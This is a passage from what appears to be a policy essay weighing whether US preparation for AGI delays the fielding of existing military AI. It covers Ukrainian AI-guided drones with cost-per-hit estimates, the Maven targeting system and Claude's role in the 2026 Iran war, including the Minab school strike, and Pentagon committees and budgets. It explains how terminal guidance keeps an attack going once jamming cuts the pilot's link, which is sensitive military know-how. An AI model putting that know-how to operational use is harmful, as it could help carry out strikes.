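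Chinese companies and researchers are far less cautious. Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, regards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces them, as a critical path to AGI. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*. Researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies have written a report on the same goal, which CNA covers in *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

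The popular contrast between an America that chases AGI and a China that uses AI often compares American companies with the Chinese government. The two countries look more alike when we compare their companies. Necessity also explains part of the remaining difference. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' choices to industry constraints as well as policy, and the most obvious constraint is a shortage of advanced chips. If China had more chips, it might put more of them into AGI.

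### Is Washington misreading the contest?

Graylin argues that using AI well matters more than inventing it first. He says AI has no finish line, and that Chinese companies are deploying "good enough" AI on a massive scale while Americans chase AGI. He estimates that the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. His evidence of Chinese deployment includes a chatbot with more than 100 million daily users and 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures mostly measure access by consumers and programmers, so they are weak evidence about military use.

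The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, agree that there is no finish line, and focus on how quickly knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods quiet, but the release showed that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines, because they depend on manufacturing skill that rivals can't easily copy.

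Critics of AGI racing can use this argument, but it doesn't support rushing AI into military use. Arbel and Tokson object to every kind of AI race. They particularly criticize Hegseth's view that "speed wins" in military AI, and fear that commanders under pressure will hand too many decisions to machines.

Ding disputes the view that China is good at spreading technology. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Inside China’s AI Strategy*, he says China ranked much higher on measures of its ability to invent, such as the research budgets of its top three companies, than on measures of its ability to spread inventions, such as the use of cloud computing. He calls this a "diffusion deficit", though he treats high-speed rail and mobile payments as exceptions. He thinks Western analysts once misjudged the Soviet Union in a similar way, by looking mainly at its inventions.

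Ding, in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, also points to regulation and a shortage of skilled people. That essay predates AI Plus, which is partly an attempt to fix such problems, so the gap may have narrowed. Arcesati, in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, is also sceptical of the newer policy, warning that Beijing's enthusiasm for AI does not guarantee success. If Ding is right, China emphasises adoption because it is weak at it. American planners could still learn from the policy, but they would have less reason to think they were losing.

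### When a technology speeds up its own development

The main objection to drawing lessons from the historical cases is that AI already does a growing share of AI research, whereas dynamos and carriers did not design better versions of themselves. This objection affects both theories. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI's holy grail*, reports that Anthropic described its Mythos model in June as edging closer to recursive self-improvement, and that Chinese developers are trying to close the gap.

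The significance of Graylin's gap of two or three months depends on how fast AI improves. If AI's performance on some useful measure doubles every year, a three-month lead is an advantage of about 19 percent. If performance doubles every month, the same lead is an eightfold advantage. A rival that copies everything may still be too late if the leader can use its advantage in time.

Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, and that diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity will probably prevent that growth. They may be right about the long run, but the pace of AI progress in 2026 gives little reason to expect a slowdown soon, and even a one-year surge could advance AI faster than a military's budget cycle could respond.

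Self-improving AI could also reduce the organisational change that adoption requires. A strong enough model might clean up old maintenance records, write software to connect incompatible databases and train the staff who use them. Under Horowitz's theory, an innovation that costs a lot but requires little reorganisation should behave more like nuclear weapons than carriers. Getting it first, or at least being able to afford it, would then matter much more.

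Ding doubted in the interview that a small lead would turn into a runaway one, saying there was little empirical evidence for it. That argument is weaker now. His example of Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, holds up better. The most important systems are often disconnected from outside networks, so an attacker needs someone on the ground to carry the code in. Stuxnet's makers also had to build a replica of the centrifuge site. Writing the software was a very small part of the cost, so faster programming would have saved them little.

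Most military equipment has the same problem. Suppose a new drone takes six months to design and another eighteen to manufacture, test and teach to its crews. AI that made the design instant would shorten the whole process by only a quarter. Stronger AI might speed up the later stages too, but factories would still need parts and crews would still need practice. The historical cases are a much worse guide to work done entirely on computers, such as finding flaws in an enemy's internet-connected software. A small team could start using a better model for this the day it was ready.

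## What does a military gain from existing AI, and lose by waiting?

Fielding AI slowly harms a military only if the AI would have helped its troops. The best evidence that some existing AI helps comes from Ukraine, where cheap drones now steer themselves through the last few hundred metres of an attack. Many people in the US military use AI for command and office work, but the evidence that it helps them is weaker.

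### Drones that finish the attack alone

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot steers using video goggles, usually straight into the target with an explosive on board. The pilot needs a radio link until impact, and the link is most likely to fail near the end of the flight. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within about 200–300 metres. Hills and buildings can also block the signal. Even when the link holds, a delay of two or three seconds makes moving vehicles hard to hit.

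Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack without a link to the pilot. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. It consists of a camera and a small computer and costs about $50 to $100. The pilot flies the drone to the area, chooses a target on the video feed, such as a truck, and flips a switch. The software then takes over. One algorithm tracks the target, another flies the drone, and a neural network updates the target's outline as it moves. If the pilot locks on while the drone is outside the jammer's range, jamming no longer stops the attack.

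In the ChinaTalk interview with Horowitz, Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, said FPV pilots had told him that average pilots hit with perhaps 15–20 percent of their drones and elite units with up to 70–75 percent. He put the rate for guided drones above 80 percent after about 30 minutes of training, based on what he had seen from the companies and other groups that build the systems. CSIS similarly estimates that guidance raises the hit rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. The frontline operators it interviewed gave skilled pilots a lower rate than Joshi's sources did, only 30–50 percent.

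Later figures come mostly from the seller. Litnarovych reports in *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones* that Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, said in September 2025 that the module had made drone strikes two to four times as effective. RBC-Ukraine relays a Le Monde report that the first ten launches in one frontline unit's tests all hit. Ten hits in a row would be almost impossible if the true hit rate were 20 percent, but would happen about one time in nine if it were 80 percent. So the module clearly worked in that trial, but ten test launches are a poor guide to how it would perform in bad weather or against a target that hides.

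The evidence from 2026 mainly shows how widely AI guidance is used. A defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres, in the three months to September, and that most of their strikes used AI guidance. The source gave no hit rate. Axe (2026) writes in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that large-scale use of AI guidance began in 2025 on first-person-view (FPV) drones and in 2026 on longer-range drones. Axe thinks the longer-range drones could prove decisive because they hit supply convoys far behind the front.

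### What a hit costs

Litnarovych puts the price of a Vyriy-10 drone with the module at $448. Azhnyuk says guidance adds 10 percent to the cost, so the same drone without it would cost about $407. Dividing the price by the hit rate gives the average cost of a hit.

| Drone and pilot | Hit rate | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, average pilot (ChinaTalk) | 15–20% | 5–6.7 | $2,035–2,713 |
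| Unguided, elite pilot (ChinaTalk) | 70–75% | 1.3–1.4 | $543–581 |
| Guided (ChinaTalk) | 80% | 1.25 | $560 |
| Guided, lower estimate (CSIS) | 70% | 1.4 | $640 |
| Guided, seller's lowest claim applied to a 15% pilot (Litnarovych) | 30% | 3.3 | $1,493 |

For an average pilot, guidance cuts the cost of a hit by almost half even on the seller's lowest claim, and by much more on Joshi's figures. The module pays for itself if it raises the hit rate by more than a tenth, for example from 15 percent to 17 percent, so it would be worth buying even if the seller were exaggerating wildly.

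Guidance saves elite pilots almost no money, because their unguided drones already cost about as much per hit as guided ones. Its main benefit is that it lets a soldier with half an hour's training do nearly as well as an elite pilot, which is extremely useful to an army that is short of people.

The calculation covers only the price of the drone. Misses also waste crews' time and put them in danger, so they are worse than the table implies. However, guidance will probably get a drone to a tank but not necessarily to the thin armour that a skilled pilot would aim for, so a hit may disable the tank without destroying it.

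Ukraine's national totals are a rough check on the hit rates. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counted 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, and Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine* (2025) reported that the armed forces expected to receive 3 million FPVs that year. That is about 27 strikes for every 100 FPVs. The comparison is loose because other kinds of drone made some of the strikes and units had probably not used every FPV by December. A government scheme also rewards units with points they can exchange for equipment, which gives them a reason to overstate their results. Still, the ratio is much closer to what pilots of unguided drones report than to 80 percent, as we would expect if most of the drones had no guidance.

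Guidance was rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served on an FPV team in 2024 and 2025, came away disillusioned, as the title *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* suggests (Jajcay (2025)). In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, still described Ukrainian drones as having limited AI features, a step toward fuller ones (ISW (2025)). Axe thinks that Jajcay was right at the time, but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem.

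The cost of a year's delay is easier to estimate here than anywhere else. If average pilots fly a million unguided FPVs and hit with 15 percent of them, they get 150,000 hits for $407 million. Guided drones would get the same number for $224 million on the seller's lowest claim and $84 million on Joshi's figure, so the delay wastes between $183 million and $323 million. For 3 million FPVs, the number Ukraine expected in 2025, the waste would be roughly $550 million to $970 million. The actual waste in 2025 was lower, since some of those drones had guidance and some pilots were better than average. The potential waste has probably grown since then, because Ukraine contracted for about $8 billion of drones of all kinds in the first half of 2026, double the figure a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine contracted $8 billion in drones this year* (2026).

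A country at peace would lose far less by waiting a year. It has no targets to strike, and it could fit cheap modules to its drones later. It would mainly lose practice, including at retraining the software, which engineers have to do repeatedly as an enemy changes its decoys and camouflage.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The Maven Smart System deals with a different problem, which is that the information for a strike is spread across too many places. In 2024 it was drawing on 179 data sources for Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Image recognition software marks possible targets in drone and satellite feeds. A user can select a target, see which aircraft or other weapons can reach it, compare them by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's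 chief digital and AI officer, says people used to do this on eight or nine systems and move each detection between them by hand.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months, which implies roughly 80,000 by May 2026.

The most impressive figure for Maven's productivity comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the American targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 people. But an exercise is easier than a war, and ordinary improvements in computers and networks over the twenty years between them must account for some of the difference in staffing.

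A much larger test began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their air campaign, Operation Epic Fury, and 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq war. Neither comparison separates the effect of Maven from that of the number of aircraft and missiles available.

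Maven's language model was Claude, made by Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets. The New York Times (2026), however, reported that Claude did not directly create targets, but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together that would be a fiftyfold gain, and one anonymous official's account is weak evidence for so large a claim.

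Finding targets faster also has limited benefit. Kane and Chaudhry cite Manson's book for a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, but the campaign averaged about 340. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted (O'Connor 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). Producing targets faster would have added little by then. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism is mainly of the leaders, but it does mean that the number of targets struck is a poor measure of what Maven achieved.

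Usage figures are an even weaker measure. *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*, in Breaking Defense, cites a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that classified use of Maven rose 89 percent in a month during the campaign, and that daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. If there were 80,000 users, each would have averaged 250,000 tokens a day, about as much as a civilian who uses AI heavily to write code. So staff were using it intensively, or had set up agents that did. The Pentagon declined to give specific examples of what this use produced in the war.

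### Errors and the strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Breaking Defense gives at least 175. US officials have confirmed American involvement to reporters, and AP (2026) reconstructed the attack and concluded that it was an American strike. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation.

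It is unclear how much AI was to blame. O'Connor cites press reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people. Recent satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance to the school, but reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared those images with earlier ones. Military experts told Semafor they did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison.

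Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that only copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. Existing AI also includes software that compares old and new images of every target, and if Semafor's sources are right, Minab is partly an argument for fielding more of that kind.

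Tech Brew reports that in US military testing, as of 2024, Maven's image recognition identified objects correctly only about 60 percent of the time. CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises but gives no newer accuracy figure. Poor accuracy may be tolerable if people check each result properly, which takes time. If 20 people checked 1,000 targets in 24 hours without sleeping, each target would get about 29 minutes of one person's attention. Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war, so the actual checks may have been longer. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that staff may sacrifice human consideration for speed as these tools become routine.

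Minab was not the only disputed strike. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House claimed all the targets were legitimate, but news organisations reported that civilian facilities had been destroyed. Without published investigations, nobody outside the government can calculate an error rate or compare it with earlier wars. Deadly mistakes were common before AI too. In 1988 an overwhelmed crew on the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

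Almost all the evidence for Maven's benefits comes from the Pentagon, Palantir or people who worked on the project. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has looked mainly at management. In April 2025 it found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide CJADC2, the wider project that Maven now supports, and was not tracking progress towards concrete goals. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a later GAO audit found the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled just three of its ten authorised posts as of February 2026, the month the war began.

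A year's delay in fielding Maven would probably have mattered most on the opening day, before Iranian commanders and mobile launchers could scatter. The two comparisons above suggest that without Maven, US forces might have struck between 100 and 500 targets that day instead of 1,000. The loss would depend on how many of the targets not struck that day escaped, which nobody has estimated publicly. After July, when the target list was nearly empty, the loss would have been small.

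### Imagery and intercepted messages

Much of Maven's value may come before anyone picks a target. In Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the footage. Satellites produce even more material. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Keeping up would take about 31,000 analysts, and the US government's own drones and satellites collect far more than Maxar.

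AI scans the images first and directs the analyst to those most likely to matter. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such tools his people spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Stanley said in September 2026 that commanders who used to wait hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026).

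Ukraine has similar tools that run on far less equipment. Litnarovych describes Clarity, a program that finds enemy equipment in drone images and marks it on a map. It runs on a laptop, more than 250 frontline units use it, and it reportedly cuts analysts' time by 90 percent. Ukraine also has Griselda, which extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. CSIS states that AI replaces 99 percent of human labour in this kind of sound and text analysis. That figure is hard to interpret, because nobody would have hired enough people to read every message, and most of this work would not have been done without the software.

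Maven also uses language models to help staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. It has a searchable library of disclosure policy, handles requests and sends out the products that staff can release. Disclosure is slow, so this feature could help a lot in a coalition war.

These official and vendor claims cover time saved, not how often the software misses something. If Clarity cuts the work by 90 percent, a brigade with ten analysts that waits a year would go without the equivalent of 90 more, or would leave most of its footage unwatched. If the true cut is 50 percent, it would go without the equivalent of ten more. Either way, the loss is hard to recover later, because a picture of a gun position is usually useless once the gun has moved.

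### Repairs and supplies

Horowitz and Kahn want Washington to put mundane uses of AI first, including predictive maintenance and supply planning. Maintenance software compares readings from a vehicle, such as vibration and oil temperature, with records of past breakdowns, and estimates which parts will soon fail. Mechanics can then replace a helicopter's gearbox at base instead of recovering the helicopter from a field. A useful audit would have to count false alarms as well as the breakdowns avoided, because false alarms waste good parts and mechanics' time.

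The clearest potential gain from existing AI is having more equipment ready to use. Suppose an army has 500 helicopters and 100 of them are awaiting repair at any time. Software that reduced the backlog by a tenth would give commanders ten more working helicopters at any time, and by waiting a year for it they would lose 3,650 helicopter-days. The financial savings could be much smaller, since replacing parts early can mean buying more of them.

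Stanley believes the Iran war revealed a need for better ways to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, Defense One reports. For example, a force that has 3,000 missiles of one type and fires 100 a day will run out in a month. A planner who sees this in the first week can still switch to other weapons or move stock from elsewhere. The Pentagon is now adding supply chains, budgets and force readiness to Maven. Stanley said Maven had already replaced "six, eight, ten" other data-analysis systems.

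This is an official's account of work in progress, and it includes no figures for savings or readiness. But it does show one drawback of delay and roughly when it occurred. When the United States went to war in February 2026, it had AI that could find targets very quickly, but it had a poorer view of the weapons it would have left.

### Who benefits from GenAI.mil?

GenAI.mil has 1.5 million users, but it is probably the hardest of these systems to evaluate. According to Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, the Pentagon has made its use mandatory, so the number of users is weak evidence of whether they find it helpful.

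Many of them seem to use it lightly. In May the Washington Examiner reported "tens of millions of prompts" from the first 1.3 million users. Even 90 million prompts would be about 70 per person in the five months after the launch, or roughly one every two days. Some people must use it constantly, so many others have barely tried it.

The Pentagon's best example comes from the 18th Airborne Corps. An official told the Washington Examiner that the corps had used generative AI to write operations orders for Latin America in about six weeks, when the work usually takes nine to twelve months. But the official did not explain how much of the usual time is spent drafting and how much waiting for comments, or whether the new orders were as good as the old ones. *'Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials have also boasted of using GenAI.mil to write reports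 to Congress. Those reports may take less time to write, but some of the time saved is lost if congressional staff have to spend longer checking them for mistakes.

Rogelberg is right that the quality of the work remains unproven. A fair test would give the same task to similar staffs with and without the tool, and have officers grade the results without knowing which staffs had used it. The Pentagon set a July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry found that it missed the deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

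Some units are due to get more practical help. Collins describes a task force, led by an Army captain and an Air Force captain, that places technical experts in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to fit AI tools into their daily work. Stanley likewise says the most successful organisations have changed how they operate instead of just automating what they did before.

If GenAI.mil saved each of its 1.5 million users ten minutes a week, it would save about 12 million hours a year, or the full-time work of more than 6,000 people. A year's delay would lose all of that time, unless users spent the ten minutes they saved on correcting the model's mistakes.

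## How much money and attention has AGI preparation taken?

Getting useful AI a year late can seriously hurt a military, as Ukraine's drones show. But AGI preparation causes such a delay only if it takes a meaningful amount of the money or attention needed to field existing AI. The clearest example at the Pentagon is a committee that Congress ordered at the end of 2025, which seems to have cost very little.

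### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The committee began as a bill that Rounds (2025) introduced in July. Rounds wanted to call it the Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee, but Congress chose a vaguer name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, when it enacted section 1535 of the NDAA for fiscal 2026 that December. The advocacy group ARI, which worked on the text, says the final version combines House and Senate provisions.

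The full text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) lists thirteen senior officials as members of the committee. Feinberg, as deputy secretary, chairs it jointly with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and Hegseth can add people from the services and the Pentagon's innovation offices.

The committee has to write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, and a strategy for adopting it, with estimates of the resources required. It also has to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing with AI, study how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect commanders, and develop defences against an enemy's advanced AI.

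The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, Institute for Law and AI, 2026) notes that the law provides no staff or budget for any of this. If all thirteen officials attend four two-hour meetings a year, they will spend a total of 104 hours on the committee, or about two and a half weeks of one person's work. If each also assigned one full-time staff member at $250,000 a year, the staff would cost $3.25 million a year, or about 0.0004 percent of the $838.7 billion in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Act, 2026*.

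Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee will get too little attention. It may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and busy members may send subordinates who can write a report but can't settle disagreements between the services. As of 30 June 2026, nothing public showed that the Pentagon had set the committee up by the 1 April deadline, or that it had ever met. There seems to have been no public sign of the committee since then, but the Pentagon does not have to announce either step, so the lack of public evidence proves little.

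Some members of Congress want to do much more. With Honor (2026), an organisation that supports veterans in Congress, lists proposals for the fiscal 2027 NDAA that include making the CDAO responsible for addressing threats from AGI. In June Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed a far more detailed plan in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026). His "AGI Preparedness Initiative" would run wargames, plan for crises, track Chinese progress and assess whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself, in one highly secure project.

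Harrigan's amendment specifies no funding amount, but it would put the initiative in the CDAO, the office responsible for fielding AI. At least half of the initiative's technical staff would need graduate-level education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience. If the CDAO could not hire enough qualified people, it might have to reassign staff from fielding projects. AGI preparation could more plausibly cause delay this way than through anything in section 1535.

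Some of Harrigan's plan would also help the military field existing AI. For example, every general and admiral would have to take a course on AI. If 2,000 senior people each spent eight hours on it, the course would take 16,000 hours, or about eight working years. But it would cover the abilities and limits of current AI as well as the path to AGI, so it might help commanders make better use of the AI they already have.

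None of these proposals was law by mid-October. At that point, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only a Senate committee.

### What the Pentagon spends on drones and AI

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security estimated in an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that AI of all kinds accounts for only about 1 percent of the US defence budget. One percent of the fiscal 2026 appropriation would be about $8.4 billion.

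The Pentagon has sought its biggest increase for drones and autonomy. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) took over Replicator, a Biden-era project to buy thousands of cheap drones. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 24,000 percent more, for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026.

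Part of the rise comes from moving money between accounts. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including training and sustainment, which other offices used to pay for. ExecutiveGov puts the request for all drone and counter-drone technology at more than $74 billion, three times the fiscal 2026 level. That threefold increase is a better guide to how fast spending would grow. Much of the money would go to things that have little to do with AI, such as remotely piloted drones.

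DAWG will probably get only a small part of its request. The Pentagon put $53.6 billion of it into a planned reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, now says the $350 billion bill is "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) includes $1 billion for DAWG. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* adds $3 billion in ordinary funding for the group's work and spreads its new drone money across the services.

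Frontier AI companies get much less money than the drone programmes. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each.

| Item | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Steering Committee | No dedicated money | No dedicated money in the law that created it | Basumallik and colleagues |
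| Four frontier AI companies | Up to $200 million each in total, under the 2025 agreements | Same ceiling; no separate yearly figure | CDAO announcement |
| DAWG | $225.9 million received | $54.6 billion requested; $1 billion in the House bill, $3 billion extra in the Senate bill | Breaking Defense; House and Senate Appropriations Committees |
| All drones and counter-drones | About $25 billion, a third of the 2027 request | More than $74 billion requested | ExecutiveGov |
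| Whole defence appropriation | $838.7 billion | About $1.07 trillion in the Senate bill | Senate Appropriations Committee |

If DAWG gets $4 billion, the most that seems possible under the two committees' figures, it will get about $50 billion less than the $54.6 billion it requested. That gap is more than 15,000 times the $3.25 million that the steering committee might cost in staff. The shortfall has nothing to do with AGI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* objects to paying for long-term needs with one-time money, and notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the last reconciliation funds almost a year after Congress provided them. So it isn't clear that DAWG could use the full amount well.

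### Are frontier-model contracts AGI preparation?

The agreements with frontier AI companies are the only public item that could make AGI preparation look expensive. Their ceilings total $800 million, which is less than 0.1 percent of one year's defence appropriation but almost a tenth of Scharre's estimate of annual AI spending. A critic who counted all of it as AGI preparation could fairly call it a meaningful share of the AI budget, although the Pentagon may spend less than the ceilings and spread the money over several years.

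It would be odd to count the Pentagon's spending on AI from companies that hope to build AGI as AGI preparation, because the Pentagon is mostly buying tools to use now. The Washington Examiner reports that the January 2026 AI strategy puts department-wide access to Gemini and Grok under "enterprise operations", where one would expect to find office software. If a staff officer uses Gemini to draft an order, the military is using existing AI, even though Google also hopes to build AGI.

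A useful way to separate AGI preparation from the use of existing AI is to ask whether the Pentagon would still want a purchase if AI stopped improving tomorrow. It would still want a chatbot that summarises reports or an agent that sorts maintenance requests, but it would have much less use for a study of how to detect a secret Chinese AGI project. Some purchases are hard to classify. A contract might give the Pentagon early access to an unreleased model, which cyber specialists would use both to find flaws in today's networks and to judge how dangerous the next model will be.

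Critics of AGI gain little whether or not frontier-model contracts count as AGI preparation. Very little public spending goes to AGI preparation unless those contracts are included. In that case, much of the preparation consists of supplying AI to troops, and cancelling it would slow fielding.

### What have leaders paid attention to?

Official orders and speeches are an imperfect guide to leaders' attention, but they show what leaders have told their staff to work on. In his AI strategy memo of January 2026, Hegseth called for an "AI-first warfighting force", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The defence association AFCEA quotes a passage in which Hegseth tells the department to rethink its workflows and tactics instead of just adding AI to them, which is very close to what Horowitz and Kahn want.

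Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, and it is the main concern of many people who worry about AGI. An official distracted from fielding existing AI by fear of AGI would be unlikely to rank the risks this way, though someone who wanted to race to AGI might.

On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update their procurement processes. The aim was "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors", according to Basumallik and colleagues. The framework that Congress ordered for assessing the Pentagon's AI models is not due until June 2027. If that framework delays any purchases, the delay will come from how carefully officials test existing AI.

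Congress has also paid more attention to adoption than to AGI. Section 1535 is only one of nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, many of which are meant to speed up adoption. For fiscal 2027, a House Armed Services Committee draft includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The Senate Armed Services Committee went further and voted to create a combatant command for autonomous systems, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). Unlike the steering committee, a combatant command has its own headquarters and senior commander.

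In a letter of 3 March, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana asked Hegseth for a staff-level briefing within 60 days. He suggested that the steering committee investigate whether AI could speed up its own development enough to give one country a lasting lead, how China might sabotage American AI, and whether the United States could detect AI development in secret Chinese data centres. He also wanted to know how accurately the Pentagon could estimate the gap between the two countries' best models. *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) includes the full letter.

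Intelligence analysts and China specialists are best placed to answer these questions, and they rarely install AI tools in army headquarters. Answering the questions could still compete with fielding existing AI for a small number of technical experts. But a briefing for congressional staff takes only hours, and a senator's letter does not require the Pentagon to start a programme.

The White House paid more visible attention to AI risk in the autumn. On 29 September Trump signed the order on the term "super intelligence", and several AI companies signed a safety accord. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is one page long and includes no penalties or timetable.

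Five days later Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force. It has no budget or statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and most of that work has little to do with preparing the military for AGI.

Some of the task force's work looks like AGI preparation. At its first official meeting on 15 October, it commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to answer the questions it was given.

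Emil Michael, one of the Super Intelligence Force's four leaders, is the best public example of AGI preparation competing with fielding for a leader's time. He oversees the CDAO, has a seat on the steering committee by law, and said in 2025 that up to half his time was going into how the Pentagon deploys AI. Spending one day a week on the force could take up to 40 percent of the time he used to spend on deployment, while an hour a week would make little difference. He may also use the force to speed up purchases, since the companies he deals with there are the Pentagon's suppliers.

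Officials may worry about advanced AI and still spend most of their time on other work, such as buying drones. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* (DiMolfetta, September 2026) reports on a survey in which dozens of officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 percent or more. Nearly half of the respondents serve or have served in the Defense Department. This suggests that some people in defence are concerned about very advanced AI, but dozens of people are a tiny part of a department with about 3 million desktops.

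### Has belief in AGI helped fielding?

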